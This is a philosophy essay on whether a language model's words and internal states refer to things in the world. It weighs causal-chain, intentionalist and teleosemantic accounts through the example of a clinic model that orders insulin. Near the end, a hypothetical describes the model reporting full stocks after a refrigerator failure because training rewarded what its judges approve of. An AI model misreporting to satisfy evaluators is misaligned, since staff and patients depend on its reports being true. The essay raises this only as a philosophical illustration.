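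For words at least, their view has the surprising consequence that examining a model's weights cannot settle what they are about unless one also knows where the training text came from. On a Twin Earth, a different molecule might do everything that insulin does here, and people might have written exactly the same texts. Developers there could train a model with exactly the same weights as the clinic's, but its word "insulin" would refer to the other molecule.

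### Which kind a naming picks out

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not in general ground its reference. He starts from a theory of explanation in which "why *P*?" is always short for "why *P* rather than *Q*?", and a good answer cites what made the difference. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ on Earth, because XYZ played no part in how the word came into use here. But since every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen, the word traces back to both, and its history cannot explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. By the same reasoning, "insulin" traces back to nitrogen, which every insulin molecule contains.

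Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could close the gap. Chemists apply "water" to pure H₂O and not to pure oxygen, but they also ask for a glass of water and expect something impure. Their standard varies even in the laboratory, where a warm water bath can contain the normal mixture of isotopes but water for some sensitive measurements cannot. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and a theory that relies on history alone cannot explain how they do this.

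Philosophers call this difficulty the *qua* problem. Anything present at a naming belongs to many kinds, and the naming has to pick out one of them. For example, the first insulin extracts came from animals, and cattle insulin differs from human insulin by three amino acids. Many vials today contain engineered versions that no pancreas produces. The Toronto group might have named the cattle molecule, a family of related molecules, or anything that works in much the same way. If the clinic's refrigerator is full of an engineered version, the manager will consider the goal met. Her reasons come from what her patients need, not from the events of 1922 alone.

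Ostertag is right that history alone does not provide a complete theory of reference. But his objection applies to how people settled what "insulin" refers to, and it applies equally to human speakers. Once a community has settled this, through whatever mix of theory, interest and correction, newcomers do not have to settle it again. A new clerk at the wholesaler inherits the word without having any opinion about amino acids. If a model can inherit words at all, it can inherit this one with its reference already settled. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

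### Whether reference needs intentions

Kripke's condition for joining a chain mentions an intention, and it is doubtful that language models have any. Koch shows that the condition can be read in several ways. It might require a speaker to intend to refer to a particular thing that others in fact refer to, or only to intend to refer to whatever others refer to. On the weakest reading, the speaker must simply not intend to use the name differently. The aardvark's owner fails even this test, so the example gives no reason to prefer a stronger one. A model with no intentions would pass the weakest test automatically. So would the ants, but they still would not refer, because no chain leads to them. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they can still inherit reference from their training data.

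Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that much more is necessary. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners take her to be talking about the cricket bat, but most people would judge that what she said is false. So her intention determines what "bat" means here, even when another interpretation would suit everyone better. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it to the conventions of one of them.

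They require only that a speaker have an implicit intention, not that she think about conventions. Sita has such an intention if her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". But they argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Models are trained to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have are about which tokens go together. The same network design can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates which kind of data it is processing. A model also encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. In their view, when a model's output seems meaningful, it is because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it.

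The claim about vectors is true only of the model's first step. As a model processes a sentence, it revises the vector for each token based on the others. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that sorting senses is not the same as intending one of them. But the clusters still weaken their case that a model has nothing that fills the role of Sita's two concepts. Ambiguity is also less of a problem for "insulin" than for "bat", although the general argument about possible languages applies to both.

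Lederman and Mahowald explain how a model's words could have meaning without the model intending anything. They distinguish basic meaning, which an agent produces directly, from derivative meaning, which copies inherit. If a page flies into a broken photocopier and gets copied, the copy keeps the page's meaning. But language models write new sentences, and copying alone doesn't explain how those have meaning. A program that picked single words at random from human texts would produce words that refer, but any sentence they formed would be an accident, like letters blown into the sand by the wind. A program that swapped the names in existing sentences would produce meaningful sentences, even false ones like "Plato was born in 1564", because it preserves the structure that held the original sentences together. Lederman and Mahowald argue that modern models preserve intelligibility in a similar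 way, since they write intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would write gibberish after training on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning but deny that models preserve it. They imagine a language with English grammar in which the words mean wildly different things. If people had written the training corpus in that language, with the same statistical patterns, the model would have ended up with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would fail this test too, since it makes the same marks from a given page whichever language the author was using, and they agree that its copies inherit the author's meaning. So a device can pass on meaning without being sensitive to differences in meaning that don't change the words. Their better point is that a careless copyist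 can lose a text's meaning, and a model changes text far more than a photocopier does.

Others look for a middle position. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning words get from their producers' beliefs and intentions and the meaning they get from the language itself. Human speech has both, while model text has only the second, which she thinks is enough to make its meaning real. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that a model's names belong to human chains, but still holds that the model's text can have meaning and be true or false.

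Pepp's distinction fits how people would treat the clinic's order. If the wholesaler sent forty vials of saline, it could not excuse the mistake by pointing out that nobody at the clinic wrote the message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this too, since the clinic has adopted the model's orders as its own, so the practice doesn't favor either account. But it does show that people can hold a text to the ordinary meaning of its words without first deciding whether its producer has a mind.

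### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy object to the whole approach. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on the mind of the language user, and that people refer by using words, which do not refer on their own. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same letters, but she treats them differently because she suspects that Luke wanted to say something. On this view, a model cannot refer because it lacks the mental structures that connect language to the world in humans.

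They also argue that causal histories suit only a small part of language. It is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. Words such as "here" and "now" depend on where and when someone uses them, and it is not obvious that a language model has a location. This objection limits how much of the clinic's sentence the causal chain can explain, as with the phrase "the clinic", but it doesn't apply to "insulin". Baggio and Murphy accept that the argument about histories is valid for proper names and words for natural kinds, though they have deeper doubts about the theory behind it.

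They also want to be able to judge what models write. If "Peano taught in Bologna" referred to nothing when a model wrote it, people could call the sentence false only after supplying an interpretation. They therefore say that the sentence is *about* Peano, meaning that he is its subject matter, although neither the model nor its words refer to him. Subject matter alone would not be enough for a goal. An order for insulin and a complaint about its price have the same subject matter, but only the order calls for a delivery. To determine what would satisfy the order, the word "insulin" has to pick out what should be in the vials, which is what reference was supposed to do.

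### Names that no human text contains

A chain of human uses can explain what a model's word refers to only if people used the word first. Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider names that a model invents. They told GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if the model did the task correctly, no text in its training data uses it for him. They also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. No one could have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

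Something similar could happen at the clinic if the model labeled Tuesday's forty vials "Batch Heron" and later told a nurse to use up Batch Heron first. The label would seem to refer to those vials, even though no human had called them that.

If models have no intentions, a name that a model invents must get its reference from human intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald examine several possible sources. One is the people who gave feedback in training, but models trained without feedback can probably invent names too. Another is the model's creators. A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought of because its maker intended its numbers to be read as temperatures, and a model's names might refer in the same way. But then if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, only the chatbot's names would refer. A third is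 the person who wrote the prompt, but the name would seem to refer even if a random process had produced the same prompt.

The fourth possibility is that the meaning comes from the readers, which Lederman and Mahowald find the most promising option for anyone who denies that models have intentions. The difficulty is to avoid attributing meaning to everything readers can interpret. They imagine a species of frog that croaks only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not be using an English word.

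A defender of chains could also appeal to Koch's point that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, as de Meyer did. "The forty vials that arrived on Tuesday" consists of words the model already has, and if those words refer, the description picks out the vials. The new name would then inherit its reference indirectly. This works well for Batch Heron and for Robespierre. But someone or something still has to make the new name stand for what the description picks out. De Meyer did this by making a decision. The model printed a label beside a description and then used the label consistently, and whether that amounts to a stipulation raises the dispute about intentions again.

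Lederman and Mahowald suggest that interpretationism would resolve it, since intentions, like desires, would then require only that attributing them explains the system's behaviour well, which they take to mean accurately, over a wide range of circumstances, and without impossibly long calculations. A falling apple fails this test, because saying that it wanted to fall predicts nothing that we can't predict better from gravity. The clinic model's use of "Batch Heron" might pass, because anyone who assumes that the model intends the name for Tuesday's vials can predict much of what it will write next. If interpretationism is true and models pass the test, the model could have named the vials much as a person would, and the demand for intentions would be no obstacle to its other words either. But interpretationism is controversial, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept it, because they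 look for intentions in the internal causes of what a speaker says.

### Broken and shifted chains

A name can pass from speaker to speaker in an unbroken chain and still refer to nothing. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and astronomers named it Vulcan. People passed the name on, but there was no such planet at the start of the chain. De Meyer took the same risk when he named a secretion that nobody had isolated. Language models sometimes invent drugs and give them plausible names. No delivery could satisfy an order for one of these drugs, however good the model's command of English, because the name would refer to nothing.

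A chain of uses can also lead back to the wrong thing. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the name from sailors, misunderstood them, and applied it to the island. He presumably meant to use it as they did, and the chain of uses runs back to the mainland, so on a simple reading of Kripke's account "Madagascar" should still refer to the mainland, but it refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. For modern speakers that source is the island, since their maps, histories and travellers' tales all come from there.

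Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapt this idea to AI systems by proposing that a system can denote the object that is the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of what a model had learned under that name, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. The theory can avoid this result if it groups information by context, because the model's statement about the credit score depends on the customer's own records. But then the theory must explain which information belongs together, and frequency in the training data doesn't determine that.

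Evans's example also suggests how the clinic model's word "insulin" might come to refer to something else. Suppose the developers train the model further on ordering and always check its use of "insulin" against the stock list, never against the refrigerator, correcting the model to agree with the list whenever the two differ. Eventually, someone could argue that the model's word "insulin" had become a name for a line in a file, as "Madagascar" became a name for an island. The parallel is not very close. Speakers could visit and describe the island, whereas the figures in the list come mostly from people counting vials, so insulin is still the main source of the information. The argument would be stronger if the staff had stopped counting and copied last month's figures instead.

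Training text written by earlier models makes the chain from words to things longer and less reliable. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, such text is a copy of a copy but can still carry reference. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, it has only the meaning readers give it, so a model trained on nothing else would have no meaningful text to learn from. Errors matter more than in human text because a single model can repeat a mistake on thousands of pages. If a model regularly confused two drugs with similar names, and later models and then pharmacists learned from those pages, one of the names could eventually come to refer to the other drug.

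Baggio and Murphy challenge Mandelkern and Linzen by asking what would follow if a model trained solely on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. A defender of the causal-historical account can answer that the model's words would refer to nothing, because no one had ever used the trails to talk about anything. Text from earlier models is different, since they wrote "insulin" where they did because people had used the word to write about the hormone.

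## Whether gradient descent gives internal states functions

In the trained version of the clinic case, there is no word to trace. According to teleosemantics, the goal can still have content, but only if training gave the model's internal states functions. Evolution gave the heart its function, but philosophers disagree about whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, can give one to part of a network.

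### Selected-effects functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the thumping contributed nothing. An item's selected-effects function is an effect that it or earlier items of its type had in the past, and that explains, through past selection, why the item is there now. Many philosophers call such functions etiological, from the Greek for "cause".

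The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Larry Wright with the first developed version of the etiological theory of function, from the 1970s. In his formula, the function of *X* is *Z* if *Z* results from *X*'s being there and *X* is there because it does *Z*. The formula is too loose. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole. His grip lets the current flow through him, and the current stops him from letting go, so by the formula, the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids this by requiring natural selection. An organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes) and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. The definition also allows for malfunction, since a damaged pineal gland still has the function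 of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Teleosemantics needs this because it explains misrepresentation as a kind of failure to perform a function.

For natural selection to occur, individuals must differ, their offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each individual leaves. Selection also requires actual successes, since it could not have favoured hearts for pumping blood unless some hearts had pumped it.

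### What one step of training does

Gradient descent changes a model's weights by the rule

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∇*L*(*w*(old)).

Here *w* is the list of weights, and *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient ∇*L* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate *η* is a small positive number that sets the step size. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

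A simplified case shows how this affects an internal state. Suppose that part of the clinic model has an activation *c*, which is 1 when the text suggests that insulin is running low and 0 otherwise. A single weight *s* connects it to the decision to order, and the model orders with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*sc* + *b*)), where *b* is another number that we can hold fixed. If ordering was the right answer, the loss is −log *p*, and the rule becomes

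*s*(new) = *s*(old) + *η*(1 − *p*)*c*.

If ordering was wrong, the loss is −log(1 − *p*), and the rule subtracts *ηpc* instead. When *c* is 0, *s* does not change. Suppose *c* is 1, *η* is 0.5, and the model gave ordering a probability of only 0.2. If ordering was right, *s* rises by 0.4. These increases shrink toward zero as *p* approaches 1. After many examples, *s* will be large if the state was usually active when ordering was right. The connection is then strong because of its effect on orders, and this comes close to satisfying Wright's formula.

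### How the two processes differ

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas the gradient gives the direction to move each weight before any weight changes. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the crucial difference between natural selection and gradient descent, but argue that it does not matter for teleosemantics. In their view, training is more likely to retain weight configurations that reduce prediction error, just as evolution is more likely to retain traits that raise fitness. Both are optimisation processes with a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

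They are probably right that functions don't require random variation. If some chemical had made helpful mutations more common than harmful ones, the organs that evolved would still have functions. But a process can tend toward a goal without giving functions to anything along the way. Water running downhill reaches a low point, but no bend in the river has the function of getting it there. Whether training gives functions to particular parts of the network depends on whether it keeps them because of what they do.

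Directed change makes that harder to establish in one respect. Suppose *s* starts at zero. The state *c* then has no influence on orders, and the first update increases *s* because a larger *s* would have helped, although it has not helped yet. That looks more like foresight than selection. The case for selection improves later in training. Once *s* has grown, it does improve the orders, and training leaves it large because reducing it would raise the loss. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With decay, the rule for a correct order becomes

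*s*(new) = (1 − *ηλ*)*s*(old) + *η*(1 − *p*)*c*,

where *λ* is another small positive number. If the connection stopped helping, it would gradually fade. It stays strong only because its good effect on orders keeps restoring it. Natural selection maintains traits in a similar way, by weeding out new mutations that damage them.

The remaining differences concern populations and copying. A single training run contains one model, which has no rivals to outcompete and leaves no offspring. Each step overwrites the previous weights, so Goldstein and Levinstein can't mean that a whole configuration of weights survives. At most, something survives within the changing network, such as the tendency of *c* to trigger orders. That tendency has no function by Neander's definition, since the model has no genes or ancestors in her sense. But she offered the definition for physiology, and many defenders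 of teleosemantics accept other sources of function.

### Learning and differential retention

A rat can learn to press a lever for water without reproducing. If only reproduction could confer functions, teleosemantics would have trouble explaining the content of anything an animal learns. The Encyclopedia notes that Papineau appealed to learning for this reason and Dretske to conditioning, though there is no agreed definition of the wider class of functions.

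The philosopher Nicholas Shea (*Representation in Cognitive Science*, 2018) also allows functions to come from learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that on his view feedback can stabilise successful behaviour, and the internal states that guide this behaviour can then acquire content. They conclude that a language model doesn't need an evolutionary past to represent things. The connection *s* seems to fit, since feedback from correct and incorrect orders strengthened it and kept it strong. But Landau and Keren also mention interaction with an environment, and pretraining involves hardly any, because the model's prediction doesn't affect the text it is predicting. In a simulated clinic, by contrast, an order changes what the model reads next and how many vials the program counts. Shea's view therefore supports functions from outcome-checked training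 more easily than functions from pretraining.

The philosopher Justin Garson proposed a broader definition of selection. The Encyclopedia reports his argument that differential retention, in which some items last longer than others, can count as selection even if nothing gets copied. His main case is the brain, where some connections between neurons persist and others disappear. In later work, Garson also required the items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Without this condition, the definition would be too broad. Hard boulders on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, but hardness is not a function of the boulders.

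A training run might contain such a population after all, made up of circuits within a single model. A circuit is a group of weights and activations that together perform an identifiable task. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a good test, an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first, the network memorised its training examples, reaching 100% accuracy on them while doing badly on new sums. It then developed a general method that involved mapping the numbers onto a circle, and after 10,000 passes through the training data it was accurate on new sums too. The network then lost the components it had used for memorising.

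Goldstein and Levinstein use this result to argue that networks do more than memorise, but it also bears on Garson's condition. The memorising circuit and the general circuit gave the same answers to the training sums. Once the general circuit was working, the memorising circuit added little, and weight decay could gradually remove it. So the general circuit lasted because of what it did, and its success helped to eliminate the memorising circuit. If any part of a neural network has a function by Garson's standard, the general circuit does.

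It is less clear how much of a large language model meets the standard. Nanda and colleagues' network had a single task, but a weight in a language model may contribute to hundreds, so it can be hard to say where one circuit ends and another begins, let alone which ones competed. Much of training also seems to strengthen or reshape what is already there, as with *s*, which had no rival. The clinic model's goal state would meet Garson's condition if, for instance, early training had produced one circuit that ordered insulin on the first of every month and another that ordered when stock was low, and the second had displaced the first. If the state only grew stronger, anyone who claims it has a function would have to rely on Shea's view instead.

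Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which help a model give true answers persist through further training because they carry information that matters to success. Florin Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics owes its credibility to the case of organisms that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when the selection is for linguistic adequacy. This objection may limit which functions a model's states can have, but it does not show that they have none, because training for linguistic adequacy is still a form of selection.

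### Features that never helped

Some features survive training without having contributed to success. Developers usually start a network with random weights. If a weight never affects the loss, its gradient is zero, and without weight decay it keeps its starting value. Part of the clinic model might respond to a token that never appeared in training. If that part did something strange when a nurse typed the token, it would not be malfunctioning, because it never had a function.

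Other features persist because they depend on weights that are useful for something else. Suppose the weights that make the clinic model order insulin promptly also make it reluctant to record vials as expired, and that training never tested for that reluctance. The reluctance is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, and teleosemantics gives no reason to treat it as a goal of preserving the records. It could still harm patients even though it has no function.

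A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that natural selection once favoured for flight, but flight is no longer the flippers' function. Some philosophers account for this by counting only recent selection. Similarly, a state in the clinic model may have helped to predict online arguments during pretraining and then survived months of feedback training that made no use of it. On their view, the state may have lost its old function even though its weights barely changed.

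All this makes it risky to infer a state's function from what it does in the finished model. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) notes a complaint that historical theories leave content opaque because nobody knows the relevant history. The complaint has some force for animals, whose ancestors are mostly gone, but developers often save copies of a model at intervals during training. They could disable a state in each copy and measure how much the loss rises. If disabling it raises the loss in all the copies from the later part of training, they have evidence that the state was helping while training kept it, although they would still need to establish which of its effects helped.

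### When developers choose between models

Developers also select models in the ordinary sense. They may train several versions with different random starting weights, data or settings, test them and keep the best. They then copy its weights onto many machines and may use another copy as the starting point for the next version. The versions differ, their copies inherit the differences, and how well a version performs determines whether it gets copied. This is much like breeding animals, and a strict defender of the selected-effects account could accept it as a source of functions more easily than gradient descent.

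However, choosing between whole models is a crude way to give functions to their parts. If one version wins because it orders reliably, developers copy its writing style along with everything else. They could be more precise by repeatedly comparing versions that differ in a single respect, but because models have billions of weights, they can do this for very few features.

Another difficulty is that developers choose deliberately. The Encyclopedia points out that if functions are to explain how anything comes to have content in the first place, they cannot depend on intentions, because intentions already have content. Any content that came from the developers' choice would seem to be derived, like the meaning of the prompt. But selection can confer a function even when the chooser has mental states. Peahens choose their mates, and the peacock's tail has the function of attracting them whatever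 peahens have in mind. It is also not circular to explain a model's content by appeal to human intentions, as long as those intentions get their content from somewhere else. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes how evolution optimised the human, the human optimised the gradient-descent algorithm, and gradient descent optimised the language model. He doubts that much depends on the distinction between original and derived content. He may well be right when the question is what would satisfy the clinic model's goal.

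### Swampman and the accidental network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of himself. This "Swampman" would walk and talk as Davidson did, but he would have no ancestors and no past. If functions depend on selection, his brain states have no functions, and if content depends on functions, he has no thoughts about anything. Hundertmark calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to standard teleosemantics. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), call denying content to such a creature "an arguably bad result".

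The Swampman thought experiment also applies to networks. A computer that fills a file with random bits could happen to produce exactly the weights of the trained clinic model. If the model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2^16,000,000,000 per attempt. The accidental model would place the same orders and respond in the same way to a message about a broken refrigerator. Yet on a strict view, the trained model's goal could be about insulin while the accidental model's apparent goal would be about nothing.

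An ordinary copy of the trained model also has identical weights and never went through training itself, but it has a lineage. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg, whose account the Encyclopedia summarises, define a lineage as a series of ancestral and descendant traits linked by the mechanisms of inheritance, and hold that a trait's function depends on the selection that took place in its part of the lineage. Copying a file can serve as such a mechanism, because if training had produced different weights, the copy would have had them too, whereas the accidental file would have been the same. If copies did not inherit functions, hardly any model in use would have them, since the model a clinic uses is nearly always a copy of one that developers trained on other machines.

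The accidental model must also have come about without a search. If engineers generated random files and tested each one until they found a model that could keep a clinic stocked, they would have selected it for that ability. Demski similarly suggests that whoever thought up Swampman did the optimising by picking out a duplicate with coherent thoughts. This is less convincing, because inventing a story does not cause the events in it, whereas the engineers' tests would explain why they kept the file.

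Strict teleosemanticists can accept the result. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes their position as holding that internal structure and lawful relations to things in the environment are not enough for content without the right history. According to Demski, Papineau compares the theory to the claim that water is H₂O. A story about Swampman does not refute a theory of what content is in the actual world, just as a story about another liquid that behaves exactly like water does not refute the chemistry. This reply seems reasonable, given the odds against the accidental model. Causal-historical theories also imply that two models with identical weights can differ in what their words refer to, as in the Twin Earth case, so the implication is not unique to teleosemantics.

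Shea replies, as Landau and Keren report, that Swampman would lack settled content at first but could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. Demski similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to improve the match between his thoughts and the world. But if the accidental clinic model's weights stay fixed, it could place successful orders for years without that success stabilising anything in the weights, so it would not build up the missing history unless someone trained it further.

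### Accounts without historical functions

Demski's own version of teleosemantics can avoid the problem. He holds that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some past process optimised it, and structurally optimised if assuming that it is optimised predicts its features well. Swampman's thoughts would be structurally optimised despite having no history, and so would the accidental model's states. But gas particles drifting through space will occasionally spell out "1+1=2", and by the structural standard this would mean something. Demski thinks people can choose between the two senses according to which result they find easier to accept.

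As a remedy, a reader of his essay proposed keeping Millikan's producers and consumers but dropping their history. A state would then have content if one mechanism produces it and another uses it in the right way. Swampman's brain contains such mechanisms, but the gas does not. The reader conceded that without a history of selection, several consumers might fit the same state equally well.

Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma, because they have to appeal to what a system is disposed to do. His main examples are the theories of Bence Nanay, who ties functions to what would contribute to an organism's fitness, and Timothy Schroeder, who ties them to regulation. For Schroeder, a state represents prey if the system that produces it would correct the state whenever it failed to match the presence of prey. If the actual circumstances determine what the system would do, states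 lose their content too easily. A blindfolded man's visual system cannot correct its errors, so his visual states would no longer represent anything. If normal circumstances determine it instead, we need to know which circumstances are normal, and Hundertmark argues that the best answer refers to design or past selection, which would bring history back into the theory.

The clinic case shows why the first option is unattractive. When the refrigerator fails and the list still shows forty vials, the model cannot correct its internal state unless someone tells it what happened. On this reading of Schroeder's theory, the state would stop representing insulin just when we most want to say it misrepresents the amount of insulin.

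A more recent proposal keeps the idea that something outside the model fixes its functions, but appeals to people's purposes instead of training. Iwan Williams makes it in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a short paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026). Williams says that a system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token.

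A component's function is whatever it does that helps the system perform its deployment function. Clinton Hurshman argued that parts of opaque networks can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers don't know what the parts do. Williams replies with the example of Roman marine concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that hinder fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but Williams argues that the minerals had the function of forming them because this is how the concrete did what its makers wanted. However, Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe partly because their harbours lasted, so the minerals may also have had a selected-effects function, which makes the example less decisive.

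On this account, the clinic model's low-stock state has the function of carrying information about insulin if that is how it helps the clinic keep insulin in stock. If the state fails to carry that information, it misrepresents. The accidental model is no longer a problem, because its states would acquire the same functions as soon as a clinic used it. Williams mainly argues that this account suits researchers who study the insides of models, because they usually want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use a model for. The roles that training stabilised may be different.

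But the difference between those roles matters when we ask what a model is pursuing. Suppose training gave the clinic model a state that steers it toward whatever its judges approve of, and the clinic then deploys it to keep insulin in stock. If we consider only deployment functions, we can say that the model fails at its job when it reports full stocks after the refrigerator breaks, but we miss that the report succeeded by the standard training built into it. The clinic would need to know that to predict what the model will do next. Williams's account also makes functions depend on the user. If a second clinic ran an identical copy to keep its paperwork in order, the same internal state could be about insulin at one clinic and about records at the other, even if both copies would respond to a spoiled delivery in the same way.

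## What each stage of training selects for

Copies of the clinic model in different clinics all have the same training history. If that history gave the model's states their functions, what the states are about depends on what training favoured. But training favours different things at different stages. Developers score the model on how well it predicts text in pretraining, on whether people like its answers in feedback training, and on whether a program accepts its work in outcome-checked training. A stage can also affect descriptive states, such as one that registers low stock, differently from goal states, such as one that leads the model to order more.

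### Two conditions for being about the world

Cojocariu rejects the conclusion of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* but calls its argument the strongest available case that a language model's states can be about things outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière posted a first version in April 2023, revised it in 2025 and published it in February 2026. The published version sets two conditions for referential grounding, their term for the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

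One thing carries information about another when a causal connection makes the two go together, as smoke carries information about fire. Every effect carries information about its causes, so this condition is easy to meet. In the 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also require the system to use the state because of the information it carries. The selection condition allows for error, since a state can fail to perform its function.

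The clinic model's low-stock state can meet the causal condition through the staff, who write about insulin when it runs low. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend such indirect links by pointing out how much people learn from one another. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in the chain that passes such information on. They also argue that this dependence on people doesn't make a state's meaning less real, because a state can get its meaning from people without needing them to interpret it. A student who learned about uranium from a teacher, for example, can still think about it after the teacher dies.

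In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the two cases differ substantially because language models depend on people's words for everything. This dependence seems not to matter to the causal condition, since information can reach a system without senses as long as the messages vary with the facts. It is more likely to matter to the selection condition, because a person can discover mistakes about things by handling them, whereas training corrects the model only through a score.

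Cojocariu thinks the causal condition, as they apply it, is too weak. A fly crossing a frog's visual field controls the firing of the frog's fly detector, and the firing stops if the fly goes away. Insulin, by contrast, is only a distant cause of the clinic model's weights. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently because going outside can kill them, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

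Cojocariu is right that the weights don't change when the world does. But activations can, because the staff's messages change when the stock changes, and the settlers could likewise describe Mars in a prompt. His example may even count against him. The obvious objection to the model's advice is that there is no fresh air outside on Mars, and this is an objection only if the advice is about going outside. He could reply that the settlers supply this meaning when they read the advice, but then the example doesn't show that the model's states lack it.

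### Pretraining and the causes of text

The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it may perform by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Whether a prediction succeeds depends only on which token comes next. So pretraining gave the low-stock state the function of carrying information about insulin only if it kept that state because the state's connection with insulin helped the model predict text.

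Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that efficiency creates strong pressure for internal states that track the hidden causes of text. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that clinic staff have 1,000 ways of writing that they have run out of insulin, and that 50 kinds of text tend to follow, such as an urgent order or an apology to a patient. A model that memorised every connection separately would need 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 of them. If all 1,000 wordings activated one internal state, and that state made all 50 continuations more likely, the model would need only 1,000 + 50 = 1,050. That state would track the hidden cause, which here is the shortage of insulin. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite Delétang and colleagues, who showed that minimising the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient way to compress the text.

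*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the selection condition, and that states in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. On this view, the low-stock state is about a pattern in what clinics write. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a reason to agree. It points out that the probability of words given the words before them drives the changes to the weights in pretraining.

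The efficiency argument explains why the model would have one state instead of 50,000 separate connections, but it does not settle this disagreement, because a summary of 1,000 wordings is just as compact as a representation of a shortage. To tell the two apart, we need a case in which the text is wrong about the stock. Suppose the staff overlook twenty vials behind the milk and write to one another that they are out of insulin. Their messages are the same as in a real shortage, so the model predicts them best if its state follows what the staff believe rather than the actual supply. But if someone later writes that the vials have turned up, a model whose state also reflected the chance of a mistake would predict that message better. Pretraining therefore favours tracking the facts to the extent that they eventually show up in writing, and otherwise favours tracking what the writers believed.

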